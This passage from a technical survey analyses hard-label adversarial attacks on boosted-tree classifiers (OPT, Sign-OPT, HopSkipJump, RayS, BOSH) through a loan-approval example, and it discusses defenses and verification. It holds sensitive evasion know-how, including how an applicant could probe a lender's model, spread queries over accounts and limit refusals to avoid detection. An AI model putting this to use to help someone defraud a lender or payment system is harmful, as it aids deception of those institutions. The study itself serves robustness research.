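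g can also jump when the model is a neural network. For example, a smooth model might have a round approval region of radius 1 centred 5 units from the original row. Rays from the row within 11.5° of the direction of the centre meet the region, the outermost at a distance of about 4.9. A ray turned slightly further misses it, and g jumps to the distance of the next approval region, or to infinity if there is none. The outermost ray is tangent to the region, so ∂h/∂λ is zero where they touch and the theorem doesn't apply there.

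Ma and colleagues call their condition on ∂h/∂λ weak and say it generally holds unless someone constructs a function to violate it. That is reasonable for a random direction, but an attack keeps turning the ray and may turn it across the outline of a region as seen from x0, where the condition fails. Ma and colleagues had a related problem in targeted attacks, where they used one neural network as a stand-in for another. A direction that reached the target class in the attacked network sometimes missed it in the stand-in, which made g infinite there, so they had to pick a different target class for the stand-in.

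Trees therefore differ from neural networks mainly in how often we would expect g to jump. Every approved cell that the training data has isolated from the others, as in region B, has edges where a small change in direction can make a ray miss the cell, which causes a jump in g. These jumps also matter for the theory, because Cheng and colleagues' convergence theorem for their minimization algorithm assumes that g is smooth.

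### When the measured distance is wrong

The search can also miss a pocket that the ray crosses only briefly. At 9°, the ray is inside region B only between distances 6.075 and 6.392. With steps of 1, the attacker submits rows at distances 6 and 7, and the lender refuses both. She gets her first approval at distance 26, and the halvings then return 25.57 instead of the correct distance, 6.075.

The same thing happens at every angle between 8.21° and 9.46°, because the ray's whole stretch in region B then falls between distances 6 and 7. Smaller steps help if they are small enough:

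| Coarse step at 9° | Coarse queries | Halvings | Distance returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 7 | 25.57 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 6 | 25.57 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 5 | 6.08 |

At this angle, steps of 0.25 take slightly fewer queries than steps of 1 because the search ends much earlier. At 45°, they would take 28 queries when 13 were enough. Any fixed step can skip region B at some angles, since the stretch inside it shrinks to nothing as the angle approaches 9.46°. This first stage is called a fine-grained search in the 2018 version of the paper and a coarse-grained search in the 2019 conference version by Cheng and colleagues. The steps have to be fine enough not to skip the pockets in the model and coarse enough to stay within the query budget, but the attacker knows only the budget and not the size of the pockets.

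Lowering the tolerance does not correct this error. Cheng and colleagues' analysis assumes that the measured value is within ε of the true one and that further halving can make ε as small as needed. At 9° the error is 19.5, and further halving only locates the wrong crossing more precisely. The procedure always returns a distance at which the label has changed, so it can overstate g but can't understate it or produce a false adversarial example.

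Leaving out the coarse steps makes the problem worse. Suppose the attacker knows of an approved applicant with 30 years in the job and 4,750 dollars saved, who lies at 9° and a distance of 30.4. If the attacker starts the binary search at once, her first query is at 15.2, and the lender refuses. She concludes that the boundary lies farther out and discards the nearer half, which contains region B. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to the original attack, notes that binary search works only in a small local region and that the general case needs the finer search first.

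The local version has a similar weakness, because the distance it measures at 9° depends on the attacker's previous direction. If she measured 6.06 at 8° and then turns to 9°, she increases the distance by 1%, gets approval and ends up at the correct value of about 6.08. If she comes from 10°, where the distance is 23.04, the lender refuses the row at 23.04 along the new ray, so she moves outwards and arrives at 25.57. Crossing the jump in the other direction also takes many queries. Going from 9° to 10° takes 134 increases of 1% before the lender approves, and 146 queries in all.

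Some attacks save queries by testing a new direction only once, at the best distance found so far. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) skips the direction if the row at that distance still has the original label, because the boundary in that direction is assumed to be farther away. This is correct if the ray crosses the boundary only once. An attacker of the loan model whose best distance so far is 10 would test the direction at 9° by submitting a row with 9.88 years in the job and 1,560 dollars saved. The lender would refuse it, and she would discard the direction even though approval begins at a distance of 6.075.

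## Minimizing the boundary distance and the first results on boosted trees

The applicant can now measure g in any direction, using several queries each time, but she still needs a rule for choosing the next direction. Cheng and colleagues use zeroth-order optimization, which minimizes a function using only its values. Their algorithm, the OPT attack, estimates the slope of g from pairs of measurements and turns the ray to reduce g. ZOO does much the same with a model's score, but it fails on trees because the score is flat. The distance g has a slope in most directions, so the approach is more likely to work here.

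### One step of the attack

The attacker first draws 100 random directions from a Gaussian distribution, measures g in each, and starts from the one with the smallest distance. To take a step from a direction θ of length 1, she draws a random vector u with one standard Gaussian number for each feature. She adds a small multiple of u to θ, measures g there and computes

ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u

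with β = 0.005. The fraction estimates how fast g changes along u, and multiplying by u turns that number into a vector. The new direction is θ − ηĝ, where η is the step size.

At 45°, θ is (0.7071, 0.7071) and g is 5.657. If u is (−1, 0.5), meaning fewer years and more savings, the probe turns the ray to 45.3°, where g is 5.627. The fraction is then −5.96, and ĝ is (5.96, −2.98). Subtracting a multiple of ĝ correctly turns the ray towards the savings axis. The opposite probe, (1, −0.5), raises g to 5.687 and gives almost the same estimate, ĝ = (6.04, −3.02), so a probe that raises g is as useful to the attacker as one that lowers it.

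This is the random gradient-free method, which Nesterov and Spokoiny analysed in 2017. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) credits them and an earlier group with showing that estimates from two function values converge faster than estimates from one. Cheng and colleagues also tried changing one coordinate at a time, but this worked less well.

A single probe is informative in two dimensions but gives very little information when there are many features. For a smooth function of 784 variables, the number of pixels in a small image of a digit, the estimate from one probe is typically about 88° from the true slope, and 90° would mean no information. Averaging 20 probes, as Cheng and colleagues do, reduces the angle to about 81°. With 28 features, the same 20 probes would reduce it to about 50°. On a neural network for handwritten digits, they got an average distortion of 2.05 with one probe per step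 (9,820 queries), 1.055 with five (59,901 queries) and 1.011 with twenty (126,486 queries). Part of the gain therefore comes from searching longer.

The probes also need precise measurements. The two values of g in the example differ by only 0.03, and dividing by β multiplies any error by 200. A tolerance of 0.01, which was fine for finding the boundary at 45°, could cause an error of 2 in the fraction. Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 reduces that error to 0.02 and takes about seven more halvings per measurement.

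The attacker then chooses η with a backtracking line search. She tries a fairly large step, measures g in the new direction, and shortens the step until g is low enough. This takes extra queries, but she doesn't have to guess a good step size in advance.

### Three steps from 45°

Suppose the average over the probes gives the exact slope, and the line search starts at η = 0.02 and halves it until g falls. (Cheng and colleagues don't give their exact rule.) The attack then goes as follows:

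| Step | Angle | g | Slope (years, savings) | η accepted | New angle | New g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0° | 5.657 | (4.00, −4.00) | 0.02 | 51.5° | 5.114 |
| 2 | 51.5° | 5.114 | (3.19, −2.54) | 0.01 | 53.8° | 5.078 |
| 3 | 53.8° | 5.078 | (−5.60, 4.10) | 0.0025 | 52.8° | 5.022 |

The first step is easy and gives the attacker most of the available improvement at once.

In the second step, η = 0.02 would turn the ray to 56.1°, where g is 5.381, well past the kink at 53.13°. The line search rejects this and accepts half the step, which still overshoots slightly. The slope has the opposite sign on the far side of the kink, so the third step turns the ray back. The line search rejects three step sizes before it finds one that lowers g. The attack keeps crossing the kink in smaller and smaller steps as g approaches its minimum of 5.

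### A start below 9.46°

If the attack starts at 9°, where g is 6.075, following the slope moves it away from region A. The ray ends in region B, where only the years matter, so changing savings just adds distance. With η = 0.02, each step removes about 12% of the savings entry of θ. After ten steps the angle is about 2.5° and g is 6.006. The attack converges to 6 at 0° and never finds the shorter distance of 5 in region A.

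The same mechanism makes the attack useful on tables with many features. A random direction changes every feature a little, and most of those changes don't affect the prediction. In 784 dimensions, a typical entry of a random unit vector is about 1/28, so raising a given pixel by 0.1 along such a direction takes an L2 change of about 2.8. Moving down the slope of g shrinks the entries that don't affect the prediction and keeps the ones that do.

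The 100 random starts would probably prevent the bad outcome in the loan example. About a fifth of the legal directions have a g below 6, so the best of 100 legal draws would almost certainly lead to region A. An attacker who starts from one known approved row, such as the employee with seven years in the job and no savings, could still get the bad outcome. Random starts are also less reliable with hundreds of features, because 100 draws cover a tiny share of the possible directions.

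### The convergence theorem

Cheng and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges if g is smooth enough. The main premise is that the gradient of g is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant L1 satisfies

‖∇g(θ) − ∇g(θ′)‖ ≤ L1 · ‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of directions, so the slope can't change abruptly. The theorem also requires the minimum of g to be finite, the measurement error to be of order βδ² at most, and β to be no larger than δ/(d·L1), where d is the number of features. Then O(d/δ²) steps are enough to reach

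1/(N+1) · Σ E‖∇g(θ_k)‖² ≤ δ²

where the sum runs over steps 0 to N. In words, the squared slope, averaged over the steps, becomes small. Halving δ takes four times as many steps, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many.

A small slope doesn't mean a small distance. At best, the attacker reaches a stationary point, where the slope is zero. In the loan example, 0° is such a point, so the theorem would hold even if the attack ended there with a distortion of 6.

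The guarantee is also weak at the settings in the experiments, even for a smooth model. With β = 0.005 and 784 pixels, the condition on β requires δ to be at least 3.9·L1. If the gradient is Lipschitz and is zero at the minimum, it can't exceed 2·L1 anywhere on the unit sphere, because no two points there are more than 2 apart. The theorem's bound therefore already holds at the starting point. Near the end, the proof also assumes without justification that the average length of the gradient is at most δ². A stricter limit on the measurement error seems to fix this, though it would require a few more halvings per measurement.

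If g is Lipschitz continuous but not smooth, it changes by at most a constant times the change in θ, but its slope may jump. For such a g, Cheng and colleagues claim a rate of O(d²/δ³). They give no separate proof, saying only that it follows by the same idea, and they don't say which quantity becomes small. It is presumably the slope of a smoothed version of g, since g has no slope at a kink.

Trees break these premises in two ways. At a kink, such as the one at 53.13°, an arbitrarily small turn changes the slope by a fixed amount, so no constant L1 exists. That rules out the main theorem but leaves the claim for Lipschitz functions standing. At a jump, such as the one at 9.46°, it changes g itself by a fixed amount, and this rules out both results. (g also grows without limit near 90°, but that matters less, because an attack that accepts only improvements stays away from there.)

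When the main theorem's premise fails, its conclusion can fail too. Among directions that lead to region A, the slope of g is never smaller than 3.75 per radian, however close the attacker gets to the minimum. In the loan model, the slope is zero only at 0°, which is the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which may be fair for a neural network with a smooth boundary but isn't for a GBDT.

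### Why the attack may work anyway

An algorithm can work well on functions that its theorem doesn't cover, and there are two reasons to expect this here.

Averaging over random probes smooths g. The average of many estimates is the slope of

g_β(θ) = E[g(θ + βu)]

which is the mean of g over a small cloud of nearby directions. This function has a slope even at a kink. In the loan example, its slope is zero when 36% of the probes land beyond the kink and 64% before it, which happens about 0.1° short of 53.13°. The true distance there is 5.007, so smoothing costs the attacker almost nothing. With more features, the cloud is wider. A typical probe turns the ray by about 0.2° in the loan example but by about 8° with 784 pixels, so it averages over much more of the boundary.

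The line search protects the attacker from bad estimates. Suppose she is at the minimum of 5. Every probe raises g, so every estimate points the opposite way, where g rises too. With a fixed step size she would leave the minimum, but the line search rejects the step.

Neither reason helps as much with jumps, because the local search starts from the previous distance. When an attacker at 10° probes at 9.3°, the search starts too far out to find region B, so the estimate never includes the very large drop that would pull her across. At 9°, on the other side of the jump, about one probe in twenty crosses it. That probe contributes a fraction of about 3,600, which outweighs the other probes and pushes her away from the jump, further into region B.

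Kinks can also cause more trouble in a larger model than in the loan example. With many features, an approval region has edges where two thresholds tie. The shortest path to a smaller distance may run along such an edge, while the slope on either side points across it. The line search then accepts only tiny steps, and the attack can stall before it reaches the corner. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens on real models.

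### The 2018 experiment on boosted trees

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on two GBDTs that they trained with LightGBM. One separates simulated particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons from those that don't, using the HIGGS dataset. It has an AUC of 0.8457, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random Higgs collision than to a random other one. The second model recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 98.09% accuracy. The attacks were untargeted and measured distortion with the L2 norm:

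| HIGGS: queries | HIGGS: mean distortion | MNIST: queries | MNIST: mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,229 | 0.3458 | 5,125 | 0.6113 |
| 11,139 | 0.2179 | 11,858 | 0.5576 |
| 29,598 | 0.1704 | 32,230 | 0.5505 |

On HIGGS, using seven times as many queries halves the distortion, and the last stage still lowers it by 22%. On MNIST, the last 20,000 queries lower it by only 1.3%. The attack may have almost reached the smallest possible change on MNIST, or most runs may have settled in local minima.

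The query budgets are modest for an optimization method. If one measurement of g takes ten queries, 20 probes take 200, so 30,000 queries allow fewer than 150 steps even without the line search. But the budgets are large for a real attack. At one application per second, the applicant would need more than eight hours to submit 30,000 applications, and a lender would probably notice that many from the same person.

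Cheng and colleagues wrote that this was the first demonstration that GBDTs are vulnerable. That claim holds at most for attacks that use only labels. A 2015 method by Kantchelian and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, had already used white-box access to compute the exact smallest adversarial change for a tree ensemble.

The boosted digit model also looks more fragile than a neural network on the same task. The OPT attack reached an average distortion of 1.188 on the network after 22,940 queries and 1.011 after 126,486, about twice the figure for the trees. A white-box attack on the network reached 0.992, only slightly lower, so a stronger attack would probably not have reduced the distortion much.

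A later rerun makes this comparison less certain. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, applied the OPT attack to what they describe as the same two boosted models. They got 0.169 on HIGGS, close to the original 0.1704, but 0.952 on MNIST, where the original was 0.5505. Their MNIST result is not far below the 1.09 they report for the same attack on a neural network. They don't explain the difference from the original, but different test images, pixel scales or starting directions could each have contributed.

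Xiao and colleagues also lowered the original average distortion on HIGGS from 0.169 to 0.103 by searching more thoroughly over starting directions. A large share of the original distortion therefore came from the search rather than the model's robustness.

Some details of the models are also uncertain. The 2018 version of the paper gives no tree counts. The 2019 conference version gives the digit model 100 trees with up to 100 leaves each, and the HIGGS model 255 trees with up to 500 leaves each. The HIGGS numbers may be swapped. LightGBM's *Experiments* (2017), a page of benchmark results, reports that 500 trees of 255 leaves reach an AUC of 0.845724 on HIGGS, which rounds to the figure in the paper. LightGBM's developers updated that page in 2020, so the match suggests a swap but doesn't prove it.

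### What a distance of 0.17 means

Cheng and colleagues don't say in either version of the paper whether they rescaled the HIGGS features. A change of 0.17 is 17% of the range of a feature that runs from 0 to 1, but only 1.7% if the feature runs from 0 to 10. They call the changes to the GBDTs' inputs "imperceptible", but readers can't check this for HIGGS from the number alone.

The distortion on the digits is easier to interpret. The conference version says, in its description of the neural networks, that all images have pixel values from 0 to 1. If this also applies to the boosted model, a distortion of 0.5505 could be one pixel changed by 55% of its range, which most people would notice, or all 784 pixels changed by about 2% each, which most people would miss.

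Zhang and colleagues later attacked a different boosted model of the HIGGS data, with white-box access and every feature scaled to the range from 0 to 1. Their changes averaged about 0.009, roughly a nineteenth of 0.1704. The difference could come from the scaling, the model or the better attack, but without knowing the original scaling we cannot tell how much each contributed.

Even with a known scale, the changed HIGGS rows might not describe possible collisions. Whiteson (2014), in *HIGGS*, lists 28 features, the last seven of which physicists computed from the first 21. One of the seven is a mass calculated from measurements of two particle jets. The attack as published treats all 28 features as independent, so it can change the mass without changing the jet measurements. Cheng and colleagues mention upper and lower limits for images but none for HIGGS.

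The tree experiment also has no other attack as a baseline. On the neural networks, Cheng and colleagues compared the OPT attack with Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method that takes a random walk along the decision boundary. On MNIST, Boundary Attack ended at a distance of 1.109 after 143,357 queries, which was worse than the OPT attack achieved with fewer queries. Boundary Attack needs no gradient either, so they could have run it on the trees too. They also didn't compute the true minimum distance for any row, although Kantchelian's exact method was available, so we can't tell how much of the 0.1704 and the 0.5505 was avoidable.

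## Later hard-label attacks and how they behave on trees

The OPT attack uses most of its queries to measure g precisely, because each new direction needs its own search. Other label-only attacks need less information about each direction, and several use a single label to decide whether a move helps. How well these shortcuts work depends on the shape of the boundary, and most were designed with neural networks in mind. Some work well on the box-shaped regions of a tree ensemble, while others work less well.

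### A random walk along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which is simpler and slightly older than the OPT attack. It starts from a row that gets the label the attacker wants. At each step it makes a small random move that stays at the same distance from the original row, then a small move towards the original. If the new row still gets the wanted label, the attack keeps it. Otherwise it goes back and tries another random move. It lengthens or shortens its moves depending on how often they succeed.

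Suppose the applicant at (0, 0) has found the approved row (4.1, 4.1), at a distance of 5.80. She turns from 45° to 47° and moves 1% closer, which gives (3.91, 4.20). The lender approves this row, so she keeps it. Turning to 43° instead would have given (4.20, 3.91), which the lender refuses.

Boundary Attack never estimates a slope, so kinks in g can't mislead it. It can also cross a gap between regions, because only the end point of each move has to get approval, not the points along the way. For example, seven years in the job and no savings is in region B, and a sideways turn of 35° from there leads into region A. But the attack's moves are usually much shorter than that, so it would probably stay in region B.

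The attack slows down at corners, where k features are each past their thresholds by a small margin and the model approves only while they all stay there. A random move that is long compared with these margins keeps all k features past their thresholds with probability 1/2^k, which is one in 1,024 for ten features. The attack then has to shorten its moves to about the size of the margins, and from there it gains very little per query.

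### One label for each turn of the ray

Sign-OPT keeps the OPT attack's goal of minimizing g but replaces each full measurement of a probe with a yes-or-no test. Cheng and colleagues observed that an attacker who knows g(θ) can submit a row at exactly that distance in a slightly different direction:

sign(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) = +1 if f(x0 + g(θ) · (θ + βu)/‖θ + βu‖) = y0, and −1 otherwise

At 45°, g is 5.657. Moving the same distance at 46° gives the row (3.93, 4.07). The lender approves it, so the boundary is closer in that direction. At 44°, the row is (4.07, 3.93). The lender refuses it, so the boundary is farther away. The OPT attack's local search took seven queries to measure the distance at 46°.

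Sign-OPT multiplies each random vector u by its sign, averages the results over Q probes, and turns the ray in the direction opposite this average. After a line search for the step size, it measures g properly once, for the new direction.

The test shows whether g rises or falls but not by how much, and losing that information reduces accuracy only slightly. For a smooth function of 784 variables, 20 full measurements give an estimate about 81° from the true slope, while 20 signs give one about 83° away. But 20 full measurements take around 200 queries, and 200 signs reduce the angle to 68°. With 28 features, using 200 signs instead of 20 full measurements reduces the angle from 50° to 25°. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which used only neural network image classifiers, their attack needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

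On trees, a single probe across a jump in g can outweigh all the others in the OPT attack, but in Sign-OPT it counts the same as any other. Trees can also make the sign test misleading, because the lender also refuses a row if the ray has already passed through region B and left it. The attacker then turns away from a direction in which approval begins much closer, a mistake that RayS can also make.

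The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT requires the slope of g to change gradually, which it doesn't at a kink. Even for smooth models the guarantee is weak. After T steps in d dimensions, the expected length of the slope is of order

√d/√T + d/√Q

More steps shrink only the first term. With 784 features and 200 probes per step, the second term is about 55, ignoring constants.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

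HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, starts from a row on the boundary and submits random points close to it. It averages the directions to these points, counting approved points as positive and refused ones as negative. On a smooth boundary, this average approximates the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack steps along the normal into the approved region, then uses binary search to move back towards the original row.

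This method works well on a flat face. At (4, 4) in the loan model, only the savings threshold separates approval from refusal, so the average over many points lies along the savings axis. Adding 1,000 dollars in savings moves the applicant to (4, 5). The line from there back to (0, 0) crosses the boundary at (3.2, 4), at a distance of 5.12. This one round achieves about four fifths of the possible reduction in distance from 5.657 to 5.

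In a tree ensemble, the normal of a flat face always lies along a single feature, but finding that feature takes many samples when the data has many features. An estimate of this normal averaged from 20 labels is typically off by about 41° with 10 features and about 69° with 83. This probably explains a pattern in the July 2026 comparison by Rajhans and Khawarev, who allowed HopSkipJump 20 samples per round. They used a robustness index that is higher when the attack is weaker. Against XGBoost, HopSkipJump's index was 0.06 higher than Square Attack's with 10 features and 0.46 higher with 83. The pattern is rough, since the gap was even larger with 43 features. Rajhans and Khawarev also attribute it to the small budget in many dimensions.

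The decision boundary has no normal at a corner. Around (3, 4), the lender approves only a quarter of the nearby points, those with more years and more savings, so the average direction is (1, 1). A step of half a unit in each feature leads to (3.5, 4.5), and the search back ends at (3.11, 4), at a distance of 5.07. The attacker was already at the best possible row and has moved away from it. Smaller steps reduce this error, but the problem is worse at corners where many thresholds meet. With five features, there is about an even chance that the lender refuses all 20 sampled points, in which case the labels give no direction.

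*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* ran Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump against a CatBoost intrusion detector. Both attacks got all 737 malicious rows classified as benign, but the median distance was 145.6, while the study's limit for a plausible change was about 4. In the untargeted version, some columns that should contain only 0 or 1 reached values as high as 247,739. Every threshold in such a column lies between 0 and 1, so a tree sends 1 and 247,739 to the same side.

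A 100% success rate is unremarkable here because these attacks start from a row that already has the wanted label, so they return an adversarial example whenever they stop. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare attacks by median distortion. The two attacks on CatBoost also ended at the same median distance as each other, 145.6 when targeted and 147.22 when untargeted. The study attributes this to the large number of successful rows. More likely, neither search moved far from its starting rows, in which case the experiment shows little about what the two methods can do on trees.

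Rounding the untargeted attacks' final rows to legal values lowered HopSkipJump's success rate from 81.8% to 42.9% and Boundary Attack's from 68.8% to 9.4%.

### Directions made of plus and minus ones

RayS, by Chen and Gu, works with the L∞ norm and considers only directions whose entries are each +1 or −1, so every feature changes by the same amount. The attack flips the signs of large groups of features first and smaller groups later. It measures the distance to the decision boundary in a new direction only if a first query at the best distance so far changes the predicted label.

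For the applicant, the direction (1, 1) leads to rows with equal years and savings. The lender starts to approve just past (4, 4), so RayS finds the L∞ optimum of 4 on its first attempt. RayS doesn't need a step size or slope, which helps because g is flat over some ranges of directions under this norm.

The same direction misses region B, because savings pass 1 long before years pass 6. The direction (1, −1) would reduce her savings below zero. If the attack clips illegal values to zero, it becomes "more years, no change in savings" and reaches region B at a distance of 6. This only works because her savings are already at the lowest legal value. If the lender also recorded debts as negative savings, and region B required savings between −1 and 1, neither direction would reach it, because she would need a direction with a zero in it and RayS has none.

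This restriction does no harm when the boundary is a single flat surface, because under L∞ such a surface always touches the search cube at a corner. But many leaves of a tree have both a lower and an upper limit on some feature, and a leaf that forms a narrow box can touch the middle of one side of the cube instead.

*ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at an approximate boundary distance instead of measuring the distance along each. If only one direction gives the wanted label at that distance, the attack keeps that direction. At a distance of 5.8, the lender approves the row at 45° and refuses the one at 60°, so the attack correctly chooses 45°. But at 8.5, the lender approves the row at 30° and refuses the one at 9°, where the ray has already passed through region B. The attacker would choose 30°, even though its true distance is 8 and the true distance at 9° is 6.07. The experiments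 in *ADBA* cover six image classifiers and no trees.

### How much the starting direction matters

All these attacks improve one row or direction step by step, so they can end in a local minimum. To measure the effect, Xiao and colleagues ran Sign-OPT on a single handwritten digit from many random starting directions. The final L2 distortion ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 on a neural network and from about 0.5 to about 1.5 on a GBDT. A single poor run on the GBDT can therefore make an image look about three times as robust as the best run does.

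One remedy is to run the attack from many starting directions and keep the best result, but this multiplies the number of queries. Their method, BOSH, uses queries more selectively. It starts with a pool of, say, 30 random directions and runs the underlying attack on each for a limited number of steps. It then discards the worse half (successive halving) and adds some new directions before the next round.

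BOSH chooses new directions using a record of every direction tried so far. It splits this record by distance into the best 20% and the remaining 80%, and estimates how densely each group fills the space of directions. It then draws 100 candidates from the density of the good group and picks one based on the ratio of good density to bad. According to the main text, this is the candidate with the smallest ratio, but the derivation in the appendix requires the largest. The largest also fits the aim of searching where good directions are common and bad ones are rare.

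On a neural network for MNIST digits, with Sign-OPT as the underlying attack, Xiao and colleagues got these averages:

| Method | Starting directions | Mean L2 distortion | Queries per image | Time at 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, one run | 1 | 1.07 | 25,456 | 255 days |
| Sign-OPT, best of many runs | 30 | 0.98 | 771,283 | 21 years |
| Sign-OPT, best of many runs | 100 | 0.91 | 2,567,382 | 70 years |
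| Successive halving alone | 30 | 0.99 | 161,183 | 4.4 years |
| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 252,014 | 6.9 years |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 829,865 | 23 years |

Successive halving saves queries, and resampling finds better directions. Xiao and colleagues observed that the best final direction usually came from resampling rather than the original pool. With 30 starting directions, BOSH matches the best of 100 separate runs using a tenth of the queries. Its average of 0.91 is also below the 0.96 they got from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had white-box access.

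For the boosted models they used the OPT attack as the base, because the Sign-OPT paper had no GBDT experiment to compare with. On the HIGGS model, the share of rows with a distortion below 0.15 rose from 52% to 81%, and the mean distortion fell by 39%. On the digit model, the share below 0.8 rose from 49% to 79%, and the mean fell by 24%, from 0.952 to 0.722. On the neural network, the mean fell by 15%. The larger falls on the boosted models fit their explanation that the boundary of a GBDT has more local minima. If the number of queries also grows about tenfold on trees, an attack that takes 30,000 queries would take 300,000.

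When testing a GBDT, the choice of starting directions may matter more than the choice between Sign-OPT and other attacks. Single runs of Boundary Attack, OPT and Sign-OPT on the neural network ended at mean distortions of 1.13, 1.09 and 1.07, respectively. These differences are much smaller than those between repeated runs of one attack on the same boosted model.

### An attack designed for tables

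The attacks described so far come from work on images. *Boundary on the Table* proposes an attack for tabular data, with separate rules for numerical and categorical features. The attack ranks features by SHAP value, which measures how much each feature contributes to the model's output for a given row. It then changes the row, mostly in the high-ranking features, until the label flips. After a binary search, it moves individual features back towards their original values as long as the label stays flipped.

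Beyond the credit data, the attacks succeed against XGBoost 96.4% of the time on a forest-cover dataset and 100% of the time on three small datasets, including Titanic passengers and tic-tac-toe boards. CatBoost is no more robust. The results don't establish that the attacks are minimal or efficient, although the paper describes them as both.

The paper doesn't tabulate perturbation sizes. The attack runs for up to ten iterations with a step size of 0.1, so it could move a feature scaled from 0 to 1 across its entire range. On the credit and forest-cover data, attacks on both XGBoost and CatBoost took all ten iterations on average. The paper also counts iterations instead of queries, although one iteration can include several queries and the final clean-up may test every feature repeatedly. It doesn't run HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT or any other label-only attack on the same models.

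Attacks succeed too easily on one of the datasets, Balance-Scale, because changing the features can also change the correct label. The features are the weights on the two sides of a scale and their distances from the centre, and the label is the way the scale tips. If an attacker increases the weight on the right until the model predicts "right", the altered scale may actually tip to the right, in which case the new prediction is correct.

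The SHAP ranking also raises doubts about the claim that the attack needs only labels. The paper defines SHAP values as a decomposition of the model's output f(x), and TreeSHAP, the usual algorithm for tree ensembles, computes them from the trees. Rajhans and Khawarev used TreeSHAP to study how attacks disturb explanations, and the SHAP values were in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for random forests. A hard-label attacker can't see the trees, the log-odds or the probabilities.

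The attacker could compute SHAP values from labels alone, treating approval as 1 and refusal as 0. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm, mixes values from her row with values from background rows and submits the mixtures. For a neural network, Rajhans and Khawarev used 100 background rows and 200 mixtures per explanation. In the usual implementation, each mixture draws on every background row, so one explanation takes 20,000 submissions before the attack begins. She also needs suitable background rows, and the targeted version of the attack uses examples of the target class, such as training data.

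The ranking may not be worth the queries it takes. Suppose an attacker uses labels to compute SHAP values for the applicant at (0, 0), with the approved applicant who has ten years in the job and 10,000 dollars saved as the only background row. Cutting the years from ten to zero turns approval into refusal whatever the savings, while cutting the savings to zero never changes the label, because (10, 0) lies in region B. Years therefore get −1 and savings get 0. An attacker who trusts this ranking changes only the years and reaches region B at a distance of 6, when a distance of 5 would have been enough.

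The attack's distance measure has the same weakness, since it weights the squared change in each feature by the size of that feature's SHAP value. With these values, changes in savings add nothing to the distance, so a row with 3 years and 4 million dollars is as close to the applicant as one with 3 years and 4,000 dollars.

### What a query budget means in deployment

At 100 queries a day, an attack of 30,000 queries takes 300 days. The lender may retrain the model several times in that time, which moves the boundary and makes earlier measurements useless. The applicant's time in her job will also have increased by most of a year. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in three days, so how well a rate limit works depends on how well the lender checks who opens an account.

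None of this restricts a lender testing its own model. On a local copy, Boundary Attack took about 420 seconds for 1,000 rows in the CatBoost experiment. A lender can run hundreds of thousands of queries per row and probably should, because a short attack makes the model look more robust than it is. A long attack shows how fragile the model is, but it is little evidence of what an outsider could achieve through a web form.

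Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) set no fixed query limit in the threat model of *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. They assume the attacker still wants to make few queries, because repeated contact may raise her costs and her risk of detection.

Hard-label attacks can be recognized by their nearly identical queries. In the 13-query search at 45°, the last five rows have between 3.98 and 4.02 years in the job and savings figures in the same range. Few honest applicants submit five applications that differ by only a week or two of employment, so a lender that stores recent applications can look for such clusters. The attacker can make them harder to find by spreading her queries over several accounts and weeks. On trees, she can also vary any column that she knows doesn't affect the label near her row, without changing the model's output.

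Some queries also carry more risk than others. A payment company may block a card after a suspicious transaction but ignore one that passes, so a fraudster wants to limit flagged attempts. The order of the search affects how many there are. Starting from (0, 0), the search at 45° takes 13 queries, and the lender refuses eight. If the attacker instead starts from the approved row at (10, 10) and moves inwards in steps of 1, she needs 16 queries, but the lender refuses only three. She can therefore measure one direction even if three refusals lock an account. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump can't limit refusals this way, because about half of their probes on a flat face fall on the refused side, and more than half do at a corner.

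A defender can also make the labels unreliable. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues trained several classifiers on different subsets of the features and had a random selection of them answer each query. In their test, 78% of the attacks needed more queries than against a single support vector machine. The test used 600 synthetic rows with ten features and no boosted trees, so it is weak evidence about real GBDTs. Unreliable labels should still hinder attacks on them, because a binary search never returns to the half it has discarded. If 5% of labels near the boundary are wrong, a search of 13 queries has about an even chance of receiving at least one wrong label. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority label, but this requires several times as many queries. The defense also has a drawback for the lender, since two identical applicants may get different decisions.

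## How close attacks come to the smallest possible change

When a lender attacks its own model with Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump, the distance it gets for each applicant is only an upper bound on r*, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. For the applicant at (0, 0), an attack that ends in region B gives an L2 distance of 6, while r* is 5.

To rule out smaller changes, the lender needs a lower bound, which is a proof that every row within some distance of the original gets the same label. Finding such a proof is called robustness verification. If an attack finds an adversarial example at 5.2 and verification rules out everything below 4.7, r* is between 4.7 and 5.2. Exact methods compute r* itself. Both need white-box access, so an outsider who can only query the model through a web form can't use them. The lender can use them to see how much of the distance reported by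 a hard-label attack is due to the model and how much is due to the attack missing closer adversarial examples.

### An integer program for the smallest change

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the search for r* as a mixed-integer linear program. The solver minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, and some variables must be whole numbers. For the loan model, the program is small enough to solve by hand.

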